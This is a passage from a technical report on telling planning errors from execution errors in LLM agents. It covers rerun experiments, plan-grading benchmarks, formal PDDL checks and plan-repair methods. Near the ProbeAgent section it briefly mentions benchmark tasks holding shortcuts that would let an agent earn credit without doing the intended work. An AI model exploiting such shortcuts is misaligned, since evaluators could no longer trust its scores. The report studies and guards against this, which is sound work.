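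DeFA's final judge decides from the log whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. A tester can check this by experiment with an executed counterfactual. The tester restores the agent and its environment to their state just before the suspected step, then runs two sets of reruns, one with a correct step substituted and one with the original step left in place. The agent continues by itself from there, and the tester compares the success rates of the two sets.

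Agents do not behave the same way every time, so a failed run might have succeeded on a second attempt with nothing corrected. Without the unchanged reruns, evaluators would wrongly attribute such successes to the correction.

A tester reruns the flight-first agent 20 times with its original plan and 20 times with that plan replaced by an instruction to compare total costs before paying. With the original plan, three runs succeed because the agent happens to pick the cheaper flight. With the new instruction, 12 succeed, and the other eight fail for other reasons, such as a wrong date in the hotel form. The success rate is 45 percentage points higher with the new instruction (60% versus 15%).

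With so few reruns, the difference is uncertain. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.136

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.136 ≈ 0.18 to 0.72

The correction therefore seems to raise the success rate by 18 to 72 percentage points. The simple formula behind this range is rough for samples of 20, and Newcombe's method, which suits small samples better, gives about 15 to 66. With 100 reruns in each set and the same success rates, the simple formula would give 33 to 57.

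The test separates planning errors from execution errors by correcting either the plan or its execution, but not both. Correcting the flight-first agent's plan raises its success rate, and it has no faulty command to fix. The wrong-weekend agent already had a sound plan, so a better one would change little, but entering the right dates would fix most of its failed runs. If the tester corrected the plan and the dates together, a higher success rate would not show which correction had mattered.

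The correction must also avoid giving extra help. A message such as "compare the total costs first, and check that hotel prices are per night" fixes the plan but also corrects a false belief. Some methods therefore add a placebo. REFLECT, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed, inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation, reruns the agent, and compares the result with reruns that receive an irrelevant message or a repair at the wrong step.

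AgentDebug, introduced in *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (2025), also reruns the agent from the step it judges critical, with feedback, for up to five attempts. Allowing several attempts makes it more important to compare the results with unchanged reruns. If the original plan succeeds 15% of the time, at least one of five attempts will succeed 56% of the time (1 − 0.85⁵), even if the feedback does nothing. A success within five attempts is therefore weak evidence that the critical step caused the failure, though the method may still be a good way to repair runs, because a user needs only one attempt to work.

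The number of reruns is another obstacle. The example needed 40 to test one step, so testing every step of a 27-step run, the median length of a failed run in Zhao and colleagues' study, would take 1,080. A practical approach is to have a judge pick out a few suspect steps and use reruns to test only those. Because judges have limited accuracy on long runs, they would sometimes pick the wrong steps, but the reruns would at least show that correcting those steps made no difference.

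### Why several steps may qualify

More than one correction can save a run. The flight-first agent would also have succeeded if it had kept its bad plan but bought the $480 ticket at step 3. Both steps pass the counterfactual test, so the result depends on the rule for choosing between them. Who&When's rule identifies the plan as the decisive error, as does Raj and colleagues' method of looking for the first divergence from a correct execution. AgentRx and EmbodiedLab use rules that identify the purchase instead. Studies that look for the earliest error will therefore find more decisive errors in plans than studies that use AgentRx's rule, which tends to place them in actions.

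The earliest error may not be the root cause. Bi and colleagues observe that Who&When usually marks the first step where a possible mistake appears, while stronger models often repair early mistakes before they do harm. AgentScope therefore picks the failure whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. Bi and colleagues also built a dataset in which the cause is better known by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the error as the label if the task then failed.

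An early change can also save a run without correcting any mistake. Suppose the tester makes the wrong-weekend agent start on a website that sells the flight and hotel together and fills in the dates automatically. The agent succeeds because it never reaches the form where it made its error, but its original choice of website was still reasonable. The tester therefore needs a reason to call a step wrong besides the fact that changing it helped.

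Sometimes no single correction is enough for the agent to succeed. An agent that buys the expensive ticket and also misreads the hotel price may still fail if the tester corrects only one of those errors. Since TRAIL's runs contained almost six errors on average, this may be common in long tasks. A tester who suspects this can do four sets of runs: one with neither step corrected, one with only the first corrected, one with only the second corrected, and one with both corrected.

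### Environments that cannot be reset

A rerun must start with the environment as it was before the suspected step. A tester can restore a simulated airline from a saved copy, but can't reverse a non-refundable ticket purchase from a real airline or unsend an email. Live websites also change between runs, which would have prevented Aghzal and colleagues from repeating their runs exactly.

Replacing a live website with a saved copy makes reruns possible but may change the task. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on live searches and on saved pages. On one set of web-search tasks, a small Qwen model succeeded 24.5% of the time with live search and 59.0% with saved pages. The saved pages left out broken links, blocked requests and advertising. An error that is decisive on the live web might therefore do no harm in the copy, or the reverse.

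Editing only the agent's record takes less work than restoring the environment, and it is suitable when an error affected only what the agent read, such as a wrong calculation in its notes. But if the tester changes the record to say that the agent bought the $480 ticket while the airline's system still shows the $640 one, the agent will be working from a record that contradicts its environment. To measure the full effect of the purchase, the tester has to go back to a point before it.

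Even a simulated environment may not restore exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this using a fixed program instead of a language model, in an environment whose tools failed at random. They saved 24 situations and confirmed with a digital fingerprint that each restored copy was identical to the original. All five copies of each situation then behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

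The program drew its random tool failures from a sequence of numbers, and the saved copies did not record how far along that sequence the original run had reached. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the fault, because they all restarted from the same wrong place.

The differences never changed the final score, because the fixed program retried each tool until it worked. A language model might react to a failed tool by changing its plan, but the experiment did not test that. In another environment, restoring a saved file had no effect until the researchers cleared an old copy from the computer's memory, and no error message appeared.

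Commercial models add randomness that a tester may not be able to control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, a number meant to make its output repeatable. None of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs are a very small sample, but a tester who uses a hosted model probably has to rely on many reruns rather than one exact replay.

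### A proposed rule for claims about causes

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a reader cannot tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or only accompanied it. For example, repeated actions were common in Kimi-K2's successful runs on ITBench, although they look like a cause when they appear in a failed run.

Their proposal covers any claim that an agent behaved as it did because of something in its history, meaning the record of earlier messages, actions and results. Such a claim should come with reruns from a restored point, in which only the suspected part of the history differs. They name four kinds of change:

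- The tester corrects the errors in the history.
- The tester keeps the words identical but attributes them to someone else, such as the user instead of the agent.
- The tester replaces the history with harmless text of the same length.
- The tester inserts an error where there was none.

Earlier experiments show why these changes are worth making. In one, researchers took wrong statements from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Models then openly corrected the statements 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A judge who read only the original log might have concluded that the model did not know the statements were wrong. Another experiment gave coding agents a series of bugs to fix in one repository. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, and 36.5% when they had to build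 on their own earlier work. The researchers attributed 48% of the later failures to what the agents had inherited from that work.

Under the proposed standard, researchers who do not rerun each case may use a judge instead if they have validated it on failures whose causes were confirmed by reruns, and if they report its uncertainty. They should also publish a "replay certificate", a measurement of how closely a restored run with an unedited history matches the original. The two runs must match at every step for exact replay. If the model varies from run to run, their results must agree within a margin that the researchers set beforehand.

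Few studies would pass this test. Two language models checked summaries of 41 papers on agent failures for studies that restored a working environment in the middle of a run and continued the same agent. One model found one such study, and the other found three. The count is only a rough sign of how rare the practice is, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp drew the papers from their own reading list and the models saw summaries rather than full texts. The review found no study that published a replay certificate.

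HORIZON's shares are based on labels from a judge that only read finished runs, and people assigned Zhao and colleagues' root causes in the same way. Both sets of labels may be correct, but they are still hypotheses about causes. The tests with human-written plans and with improved tools are experiments, but each changed the whole run. They can show that better plans or clearer tool results would help on average, but not which step caused a particular run to fail.

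The proposal has had little testing. Neither of the two measurements that Pakhomov and Nijkamp report follows the full standard, and they have not run the larger experiment they designed to compare kinds of history. The main part of that experiment would rerun each of 288 restored situations three times with each of eight versions of the history, for a total of 6,912 reruns. They estimate that it could reliably detect a difference of about 8 to 10 percentage points. Detecting a much smaller difference would take several times as many reruns.

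## Tests that measure planning on its own

Evaluators who label or rerun failed runs start with a failure and have to work out whether planning caused it. They can avoid much of that work by designing a test specifically for planning. They can grade the plan before the agent acts on it, check the plan against formal rules, or replace the agent's plan or executor with a better one and measure the change in success.

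### Grading a plan before anything runs

In the Agent Planning Benchmark, a judge grades plans and proposed actions that are never carried out. Sun and colleagues built 4,209 cases in 22 areas of work, such as financial modelling and travel, and divided them among five settings.

| Setting | Cases | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 1,109 | Write the complete plan in one pass |
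| Step-wise | 900 | Supply the next one to three actions |
| Extraneous tools | 1,500 | Plan with 2 to 10 irrelevant tools in the list |
| Broken tool | 300 | Choose the next action after a tool fails |
| Unsolvable | 400 | Refuse a task that nobody could complete |

The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each answer with a reference solution. It decides whether the answer is correct, then grades it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which separates near misses from plans that are far off. It also sorts any errors into six categories, and one answer can have several.

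| Error | Meaning | GPT-5, holistic | GPT-5, step-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Misunderstanding the goal | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| E2 | Leaving out part of the task, or stopping too early | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| E3 | Breaking a stated constraint | 16.4% | 5.9% |
| E4 | Faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite or a bad order | 6.3% | 16.3% |
| E5 | Misusing a tool | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| E6 | Inventing a tool or a fact | 3.8% | 0.0% |

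The flight-first agent's plan would probably get an E4, because it spends money before the agent has the hotel price. The wrong-weekend agent would pass, since its plan was sound and it made its mistake while filling in a form. The per-night agent would probably pass the holistic test too, because the agent gets no prices until a tool returns them. The holistic test can catch a bad plan without penalising bad execution, but it misses false beliefs that arise during the run.

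The answer format also limits what the holistic test can measure. The model must return a single sequence of tool calls, so a condition such as "if no hotel fits, try an earlier flight" can appear only in the accompanying summary. The prompt also tells the model to assume every tool works.

GPT-5 wrote a correct plan in 74.5% of the holistic cases and chose correct next actions in 77.4% of the step-wise cases. The gap was much wider for the older GPT-4o, at 19.5% and 57.6%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a complete strategy takes more than a series of sensible next steps. Within the step-wise test, every model also did worse when it had to supply the next three actions than when it had to supply only one.

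The gap between the two settings is hard to interpret because the judge's instructions differ. The judge is told to focus on whether a holistic plan could solve the task, but to count any step that might fail in a step-wise answer as an error. If the step-wise grading is stricter, the models have more difficulty with complete plans than the scores suggest.

### Irrelevant tools and impossible tasks

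Sun and colleagues took 150 of the holistic cases and added tools that sounded relevant but didn't help. One tool added to a request to analyse a company's shares, for example, fetched the company's logo. GPT-5's share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. On 150 step-wise cases, it fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model writing a whole plan has more chances to pick a wrong tool, and that one wrong choice can spoil the steps after it.

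Part of the 22-point drop comes from the scoring rule. The judge had to mark any use of an added tool as an E5 error, and any error made a plan incorrect. A plan that fetched the logo and then did the whole analysis properly would fail, although the user would have got what she asked for. GPT-5 used added tools 115 times in 750 holistic plans. Even if each use caused a different, otherwise correct plan to fail, the rule would explain only about 15 of the 22 points. GPT-5 must also have made other mistakes that it did not make with the shorter list.

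A small drop in score does not show that a model is robust either. Qwen3VL-32B, an open model, used the added tools 108 times, but its score fell by only 1.5 points. Two thirds of its plans were already wrong, so using the added tools probably made no difference in many cases.

For the unsolvable setting, Sun and colleagues made 100 holistic tasks impossible in four ways. The table shows the share of tasks each model refused.

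| Why the task is impossible | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting requirements | The task requires a check by a service that is down | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| Missing information | The user refers to a restaurant named in a meeting | 40% | 43% | 19% |
| Removed tool | The task requires clicking, but no tool can click | 75% | 65% | 16% |
| Missing image | The user asks about a screenshot that isn't there | 89% | 16% | 53% |

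The models differ most on tasks with missing images and removed tools, which an average would not show. All three did poorly when information was missing, even though the judge also accepted asking the user a question as a refusal. For example, an agent might pick a restaurant and book a table there instead of asking which one the user meant. The standard holistic prompt says that the tools can fully solve the request, so a model that received this line with an impossible task would have had some reason to continue.

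The broken-tool setting tests a small part of replanning. A tool fails, and a substitute with a different name becomes available. GPT-5 switched to the substitute in 76.3% of cases and tried the broken tool again in 5.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried it again in 24.3%. Each case ends after one action, so the scores do not measure whether the agent would have completed the task.

### How far to trust the grades

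People also graded 720 of the answers, and the judge agreed with them on 92.2%. It did nearly as well on 54 correct answers that used a different approach from the reference solution, so it does not simply reward similarity. When the judge had no reference solution, agreement fell to 80.8%. Developers who use a model to grade plans for their own tasks will often have no reference, so they can expect the judge to be wrong about roughly one plan in five.

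Errors at that rate matter when two models are close. In the graded sample of about 60 answers from each model, people put GPT-5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro by 87% to 78%. Gemini 3 Pro, whose own answers were among those it judged, put GPT-5 ahead by 85% to 82%. The two gaps differ by only about three answers, too few to show that Gemini 3 Pro favoured its own answers, but GPT-5's overall lead on holistic plans is also only about three points.

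Many of the cases are partly synthetic. To make them harder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote requests from four existing datasets, invented extra tools and simulated the tools' replies. One original request was to work out, from a photograph of the menu, how much to pay for the beer on a table. In the new version, the model must also add a service charge and sales tax, split the bill between three people, look for discounts and verify the country where the beer was made. Few users would ask for all of that, and a model that plans well for such requests may not plan equally well for real ones. Sun and colleagues took 370 of the holistic cases from real use of an online agent, and two of the authors checked every holistic case.

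In the step-wise test, the E5 category includes passing a wrong or vague value to the right tool, which is closer to an execution error than a planning error. This has a limited effect on GPT-5's scores. If all its E5 errors were execution errors and none of those answers had another fault, its step-wise score for planning alone would be 85.6% instead of 77.4%, and its holistic score would rise only to 76.8%.

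Since nobody carries out these plans, a grade of "correct" means only that the judge expects the plan to work. Sun and colleagues did run a smaller set of plans in two simulated environments, where plans revised after the judge's criticism led to better results.

### Checking a three-step plan by hand

A program can replace the judge if someone writes down each action's preconditions and effects, as in PDDL. A state is the set of facts true at one moment, and the goal is the set of facts that must hold at the end.

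Let s₀ be the starting state, and let γ(s, a) be the state that action *a* produces from state *s*. It exists only if *s* contains all the preconditions of *a*. A plan of *T* actions then produces the states

s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂), …, s_T = γ(s_{T−1}, a_T)

The plan is executable if every one of these states exists. It is valid if the last state also contains the goal.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck that must deliver a package from Paris to London. If the truck and the package both start in Paris and a route joins the two cities, the plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

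| Action | Preconditions | Do they hold? | Facts removed | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load in Paris | Truck in Paris, package in Paris | Yes | Package in Paris | Package in truck |
| Drive to London | Truck in Paris, route to London | Yes | Truck in Paris | Truck in London |
| Unload in London | Truck in London, package in truck | Yes | Package in truck | Package in London |

The goal, "package in London", is true at the end, so the plan is valid. If the truck drove before loading, the plan would fail at the second action, because the truck would be in London and the package still in Paris. If the plan left out the last action, it would be executable but not valid, since the package would still be in the truck.

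A checker of this kind needs no reference plan, accepts any valid route to the goal, and gives the same result each time it checks a given plan. It also reports the first action whose preconditions fail, but that may not be where the planner went wrong. Suppose the only precondition for a purchase on the trip is having enough money. The agent has $900, so it can buy the $640 ticket. The checker then reports the $300 hotel payment as the failure, because only $260 remains, although the mistake was buying the expensive ticket.

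A formal check of a plan is only as accurate as the rules it uses. A person can write these rules for a simulated world of trucks and packages, but few websites come with a complete list of what each button requires and does. Formal checks therefore measure planning most reliably in small artificial worlds.

### PlanBench and its successors

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) introduced a set of such worlds for testing language models. Earlier claims that models could plan were mostly based on everyday tasks, where a model may just recall a familiar procedure. PlanBench instead used problems from automated planning research, including Blocksworld, in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Even the best models of the time did poorly at writing plans. Their plans often looked plausible but failed the formal check, especially when random strings replaced the names of actions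 and objects.

*ACPBench* (2024) breaks planning into seven smaller reasoning tasks, such as deciding whether an action is possible in a given state. A model may fail to produce a valid plan for any of several reasons, and testing each task separately can help to find which.

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues wrote a much harder test, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains, and gave each model the rules in PDDL. The models had no tools, so they could not run a program to search for a plan. For comparison, they gave three classical planners, programs that search for a valid plan, 30 minutes per problem. Two of these planners had won tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

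| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that frontier models now rival the best classical planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems and the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 234, but this lead depends on two domains with repetitive solutions, Childsnack and Spanner. Gemini solved 89 of the 90 problems in those domains, while Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini solved 156. The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while the models needed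 large clusters of specialised chips.

Random names make it harder for a model to rely on familiar words, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it still recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. Recognising them seems not to have protected it from the effect of renaming. It solved seven fewer problems in the domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the other four (134, down from 141).

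These results weaken the idea that strong models fail as agents because they cannot put many steps in order. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. But each model received a complete and accurate description of the starting state and every action, which an agent on an unfamiliar website does not have. A model could do well on these tests and still plan badly on a website because it does not know what the site allows.

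### Planning and acting under the same rules

Most formal tests require only a written plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* also had models act one step at a time under the same rules. It uses 50 tasks in five domains, one of which is assigning hospital patients to suitable beds. The models read the rules in ordinary English, and a hidden PDDL version is used to check whether each action is allowed. The paper tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of these is a reasoning model, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current frontier models plan.

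GPT-4o did best on the 40 solvable tasks, writing valid plans for 77.5% of them when prompted to reason first. As an agent, it completed at most 40%. The environment can't explain this drop, because an agent could have read the complete task in four calls, written a plan as before, and carried it out within its call limit.

Execution errors, in the narrow sense, are also an unlikely explanation, since each action takes one simple call and a badly formed call does no harm. The paper suggests that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. Only 7.3% of their actions followed a fresh check of the state, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure.

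In this test, one forbidden action ends the run, which happened in about two thirds of the agents' runs on solvable tasks. A real website would often show an error message and let the agent try again, so the fall from 77.5% to 40% probably exaggerates how much worse agents do when they act step by step.

Formal rules also let researchers prove that a task has no solution. The models recognised this in only 32 of 360 runs on unsolvable tasks, and wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 runs. GPT-4o recognised that the task was unsolvable in 14 of its 90 runs, or 16%, but it refused 53% of the impossible tasks in the Agent Planning Benchmark. That benchmark usually makes the obstacle obvious, for example by stating that a required service is down. In the formal tasks, the model has to work out the consequences of a change, such as removing the only truck in the destination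 city. A high refusal rate on one kind of task is therefore poor evidence that a model will do well on the other.

### Exchanging the plan and the executor

A grade or a formal check can show that a plan is bad, but not how many more tasks the agent would complete with a good one. To measure that, a tester can run the same tasks with four combinations of plan and executor, pairing either the agent's own plan or a reference plan from a person or a solver with either the agent's own executor or a reference executor, such as a stronger model or a person.

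Take an invented agent with these success rates:

| | Agent's own executor | Reference executor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own plan | 30% | 60% |
| Reference plan | 40% | 90% |

Better plans add 10 points with the agent's own executor and 30 points with the reference executor. Improving both the plans and the executor adds 60 points. A developer who improves the plans first would credit planning with 10 of those points (17%), while one who improves the executor first would credit it with 30 (50%). Neither order is more correct, so there is no single correct figure for the share of the agent's failures caused by planning.

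The formula S = p × e shows why this happens. Raising the share of sound plans from *p* to *p′* adds

(p′ − p) × e

to the success rate, so a better plan is worth more when the executor is better. A good plan does nothing in a run where the agent enters the wrong dates.

A tester can average the two orders, which gives planning 20 points and execution 40. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It divides the credit fairly, but to predict the effect of improving only the plans, the developer needs the 10-point figure from the first column.

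Better execution can also make planning matter less. In *Plan-and-Patch*, the choice of plans mattered much less to the strong executor, Sonnet 5, than to the weak one, perhaps because Sonnet 5 repaired or ignored bad steps. Whether better execution raises or lowers the value of planning therefore depends on how free the executor is to depart from the plan.

The study did not include plans that someone had verified as sound. Aghzal and colleagues gave human plans to the agent's own executor, and Sun and colleagues also kept the executor fixed when they tested revised plans. None of these experiments fills all four cells of the table.

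Small samples make the results uncertain. If the tester runs 100 tasks in each cell, with separate tasks for each cell, the 95% interval for the 10-point gain from better plans is about −3 to 23 points, so the data would be compatible with no gain. The 20-point difference between that gain and the 30-point gain would have a wider interval, about 3 to 37 points, because it combines the errors of all four cells. Using the same tasks in every cell usually narrows these intervals, because hard tasks then lower all four rates together.

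Exchanging the agent's plan or executor for a reference one works only if the exchange changes nothing else. A stronger executor may write a new plan without reporting it, and its success would then look like evidence that the agent's plan was good. The tester can limit this by telling the executor to follow the plan and recording any departures. A reference plan, like a correction in a rerun, can also supply a missing fact, such as that the hotel's prices are per night. The tester can separate the effects of the fact and the plan by also varying whether the agent receives the fact, which doubles the number of combinations to eight.

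Agents that choose one action at a time have no complete plan to replace. The tester can instead have a person choose each subgoal for the agent to carry out, but the person then sees each result before choosing the next subgoal. The comparison would therefore measure the person's replanning as well as the quality of a plan written in advance.

### Turning an explanation into new tests

An agent that makes a planning mistake in a single run may plan badly in general, or it may have made the mistake only because of some peculiarity of the task. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations by creating new tasks in which the same mistake could occur.

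Each explanation has four parts: the wrong or missing action, the stage of the task where it occurred, the condition that triggered it, and the correction. The flight-first agent did not compare total costs, which it should have done before the first payment. The trigger is that the two purchases share one budget and the agent cannot undo the first. The correction is to compare totals before paying.

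ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger and change the setting. In one, the agent might have to hire a venue and a caterer, and in another, buy a machine part and pay for its installation. The same agent attempts each sibling, and a language model judges whether the agent repeats the mistake. ProbeAgent classifies the mistake as an agent behaviour if at least three siblings are tested and the mistake recurs in at least two thirds of them.

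Huang and colleagues took 119 explanations as far as this stage.

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The mistake recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| It recurred in at least two thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Among the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half described a mistake that never recurred. A developer who changed the agent after reading each failed run would often have been fixing something that happened once. But a mistake that doesn't recur may still have been real, because the explanation may have named the wrong trigger or the agent may make the mistake only occasionally.

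A mistake can also easily pass the test for an agent behaviour by chance, because it counts as recurring in a sibling if it appears in any of the runs there. With three runs per sibling, a mistake that the agent makes 30% of the time, regardless of the trigger, would appear in a given sibling 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) and in at least two of three siblings 73% of the time. To show that the trigger matters, the tester would also need tasks without it, such as the same trip with refundable tickets. If the agent pays for the flight first in both versions, the refund rule did not cause its choice.

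ProbeAgent's main data come from 22 combinations of model and scaffold, with models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures with explanations, grouped them by cause and produced 536 descriptions of shared mistakes. One group contains five failures by GPT-5.4-nano, GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, in which the agent kept planning a necessary tool call but never made it. A benchmark that grades only the written plan could give such an agent full marks.

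The descriptions seem fairly accurate. Two people each checked 30 failures against two descriptions, the one ProbeAgent had assigned and a similar one from another group. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of the alternatives.

Building valid tasks was hard. ProbeAgent first checks that a reference solution passes each new test and that doing nothing fails. Over 1,451 rounds of construction, 349 candidates failed this check. A separate reviewing agent, which compared each task's instructions with its environment and scoring code, rejected another 638 that had passed. The most common defect, which it found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that would have let an agent earn credit, and so appear to plan well, without doing the intended work.

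## Whether a better plan raises task success

If bad plans cause most agent failures, giving agents better plans should raise their success rates. A short formula shows by how much. Let *g* be the success rate of runs that start from a sound plan, and *q* the success rate of runs that start from an unsound one. Raising the share of sound plans from *p* to *p′* then changes the success rate by

ΔS = (p′ − p) × (g − q)

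Better planning raises task success a lot only if it makes many more plans sound and a sound plan makes success much more likely than a flawed one. If an agent ignores its plan, it is equally likely to succeed with a sound plan or a flawed one, so better planning doesn't change the result.

### Revising a plan after criticism

The Agent Planning Benchmark (Sun et al.) tested whether correcting plans helps on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, in which an agent uses tools such as messaging and phone settings, and 200 from τ²-bench, the set of customer-service conversations. Each model attempted the tasks in three ways: acting without a written plan, writing a plan and then acting, and revising that same plan once before acting. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, critiqued the plan before the revision, giving a grade, the types of error and an explanation.

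| Environment | Model | No plan | First plan | Revised plan | Plans judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox (similarity, %) | GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 61.5% → 84.5% |
| | Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 75.5% → 88.0% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 81.5% → 92.0% |
| τ²-bench (average reward) | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 35.0% → 65.5% |
| | Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 32.5% → 62.5% |
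| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 43.0% → 83.5% |

Revised plans scored higher than first plans in all six comparisons, by 3.4 to 5.5 similarity points on ToolSandbox and by 0.03 to 0.07 in reward on τ²-bench. If the reward works like a success rate, a gain of 0.07 on 200 tasks could be due to chance, because the 95% interval would extend about 0.10 on either side. The six gains together are stronger evidence than any one alone.

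On τ²-bench, reward rose much less than the share of plans judged correct, which rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. Dividing each model's gain in reward by its rise in judged correctness gives an estimate of *g* − *q*, which is 0.23 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.10 for Qwen3-VL-235B. By this estimate, turning a plan judged wrong into one judged right raised the chance of success by only 10 to 23 points. For the Qwen model, writing any plan at all raised reward more (0.11) than correcting the plan did (0.03).

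The agents in the experiment also had help from a newer model, so the results don't show how well agents can repair their own plans. Sun and colleagues tested self-correction separately on six open models, without carrying out the plans. When a model criticised its own complete plans using the benchmark's list of error types, the share judged correct rose by 13 to 29 percentage points. Without the list, the change ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. Models that reconsidered their next few actions, rather than a complete plan, mostly did worse, in one case by 17 points. Sun and colleagues attribute this to over-correction.

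The list of common errors may have such a large effect because it helps a model write plans that work better, or only because it helps the model write plans that a judge using the same list will accept. The second explanation would account for part of the gap between grades and rewards on τ²-bench.

### Checking plans against past mistakes

The criticism can also come from an agent's own past attempts. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model compare successful and failed attempts at the same questions and describe the planning mistakes that separated them. After merging and editing, three mistakes remained: failing to check an answer against every requirement, choosing a tool that can't do the job, and reading sources too superficially. Before the agent acts, PreFlect checks its plan for these mistakes and revises the plan if it finds any. The agent can also replan during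 the run, and PreFlect checks each new plan the same way.

An ordinary agent using GPT-4.1 correctly answered 46.1% of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and other tools. The same agent with PreFlect answered 58.2% correctly. Two methods in which the agent reflects only after acting each reached 49.7%.

| Version, with GPT-4.1 | All questions | Easiest level | Hardest level |
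|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 46.1% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| PreFlect without the list of mistakes | 50.3% | 58.5% | 23.1% |
| PreFlect without replanning | 51.5% | 54.7% | 34.6% |
| Full PreFlect | 58.2% | 71.7% | 38.5% |

The version without replanning comes closest to testing a better initial plan alone. It gained 5.5 points, or nine questions, less than half the gain from full PreFlect. On the easiest questions it did slightly worse than the ordinary agent. With a sample of 165 questions, differences of this size could be due to chance, although full PreFlect also raised the score of a second agent system, OWL, from 50.3% to 60.6%.

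Replanning mattered on one of the hardest questions, which asked for the meaning of a symbol in the banner of a website that had gone offline. After 14 steps of searches that failed to find the answer, the agent planned to fetch a saved picture of the banner from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. PreFlect's check showed that the available tool could not retrieve images, so the agent read the saved page's text instead, found a link to a glossary of symbols and answered correctly. The plan that worked depended on what the agent had learned from those 14 steps, so a better first plan might not have been possible.

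### Repairing a run from the first bad step

PIVOT (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) is a method that repairs an agent's run as well as its plan. The agent writes a plan, then regularly compares the results of its actions with what the plan assumed. When they conflict, it looks for the earliest step that the evidence contradicts, keeps everything before that step and rewrites the rest. At the end, it checks its answer against every requirement in the request.

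The main test used 120 travel tasks from DeepPlanning, a benchmark where the agent must produce an itinerary that meets the user's constraints. The itinerary is the agent's answer, not its plan, which is how it intends to gather the facts and put the itinerary together. Without outside feedback, PIVOT raised the scores of all five models, including Qwen3-235B from 28.3% to 39.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 86.0% to 89.3%.

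Zhang and colleagues then removed one stage at a time. The average score fell by 13.3 points without the final check, 11.4 without the initial plan, 10.8 without the repair of later steps, and 4.2 without the comparison with evidence. The initial plan clearly helps, but without the final check, four of the five models scored below an ordinary ReAct agent, even though they still wrote and repaired plans. The agent also learns from the final check which requirements it has missed, so removing the check probably weakens the repair stage too.

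The failed runs suggest why the check matters so much. In 27 of the 112, a program found that the itinerary contradicted a tool result. In all 27, the agent had retrieved the correct value but wrote the wrong one when putting the itinerary together. The plan to look up the value was sound and the agent followed it, so these are errors of execution. The method could not find the cause of the other 85 failures, some of which may have begun in the plan.

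Zhang and colleagues also gave the agent feedback from the benchmark's scoring program, which identified the requirements its answer had broken but not how to fix them. On shopping tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 55.8% to 98.3% and Qwen3-235B's from 20.0% to 76.7%. These scores are an upper bound, because no real user could offer such exact feedback. The models could usually produce a correct answer once their errors were pointed out, which suggests that noticing the errors was harder for them than planning a solution.

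### Replacing the model's plan with a computed one

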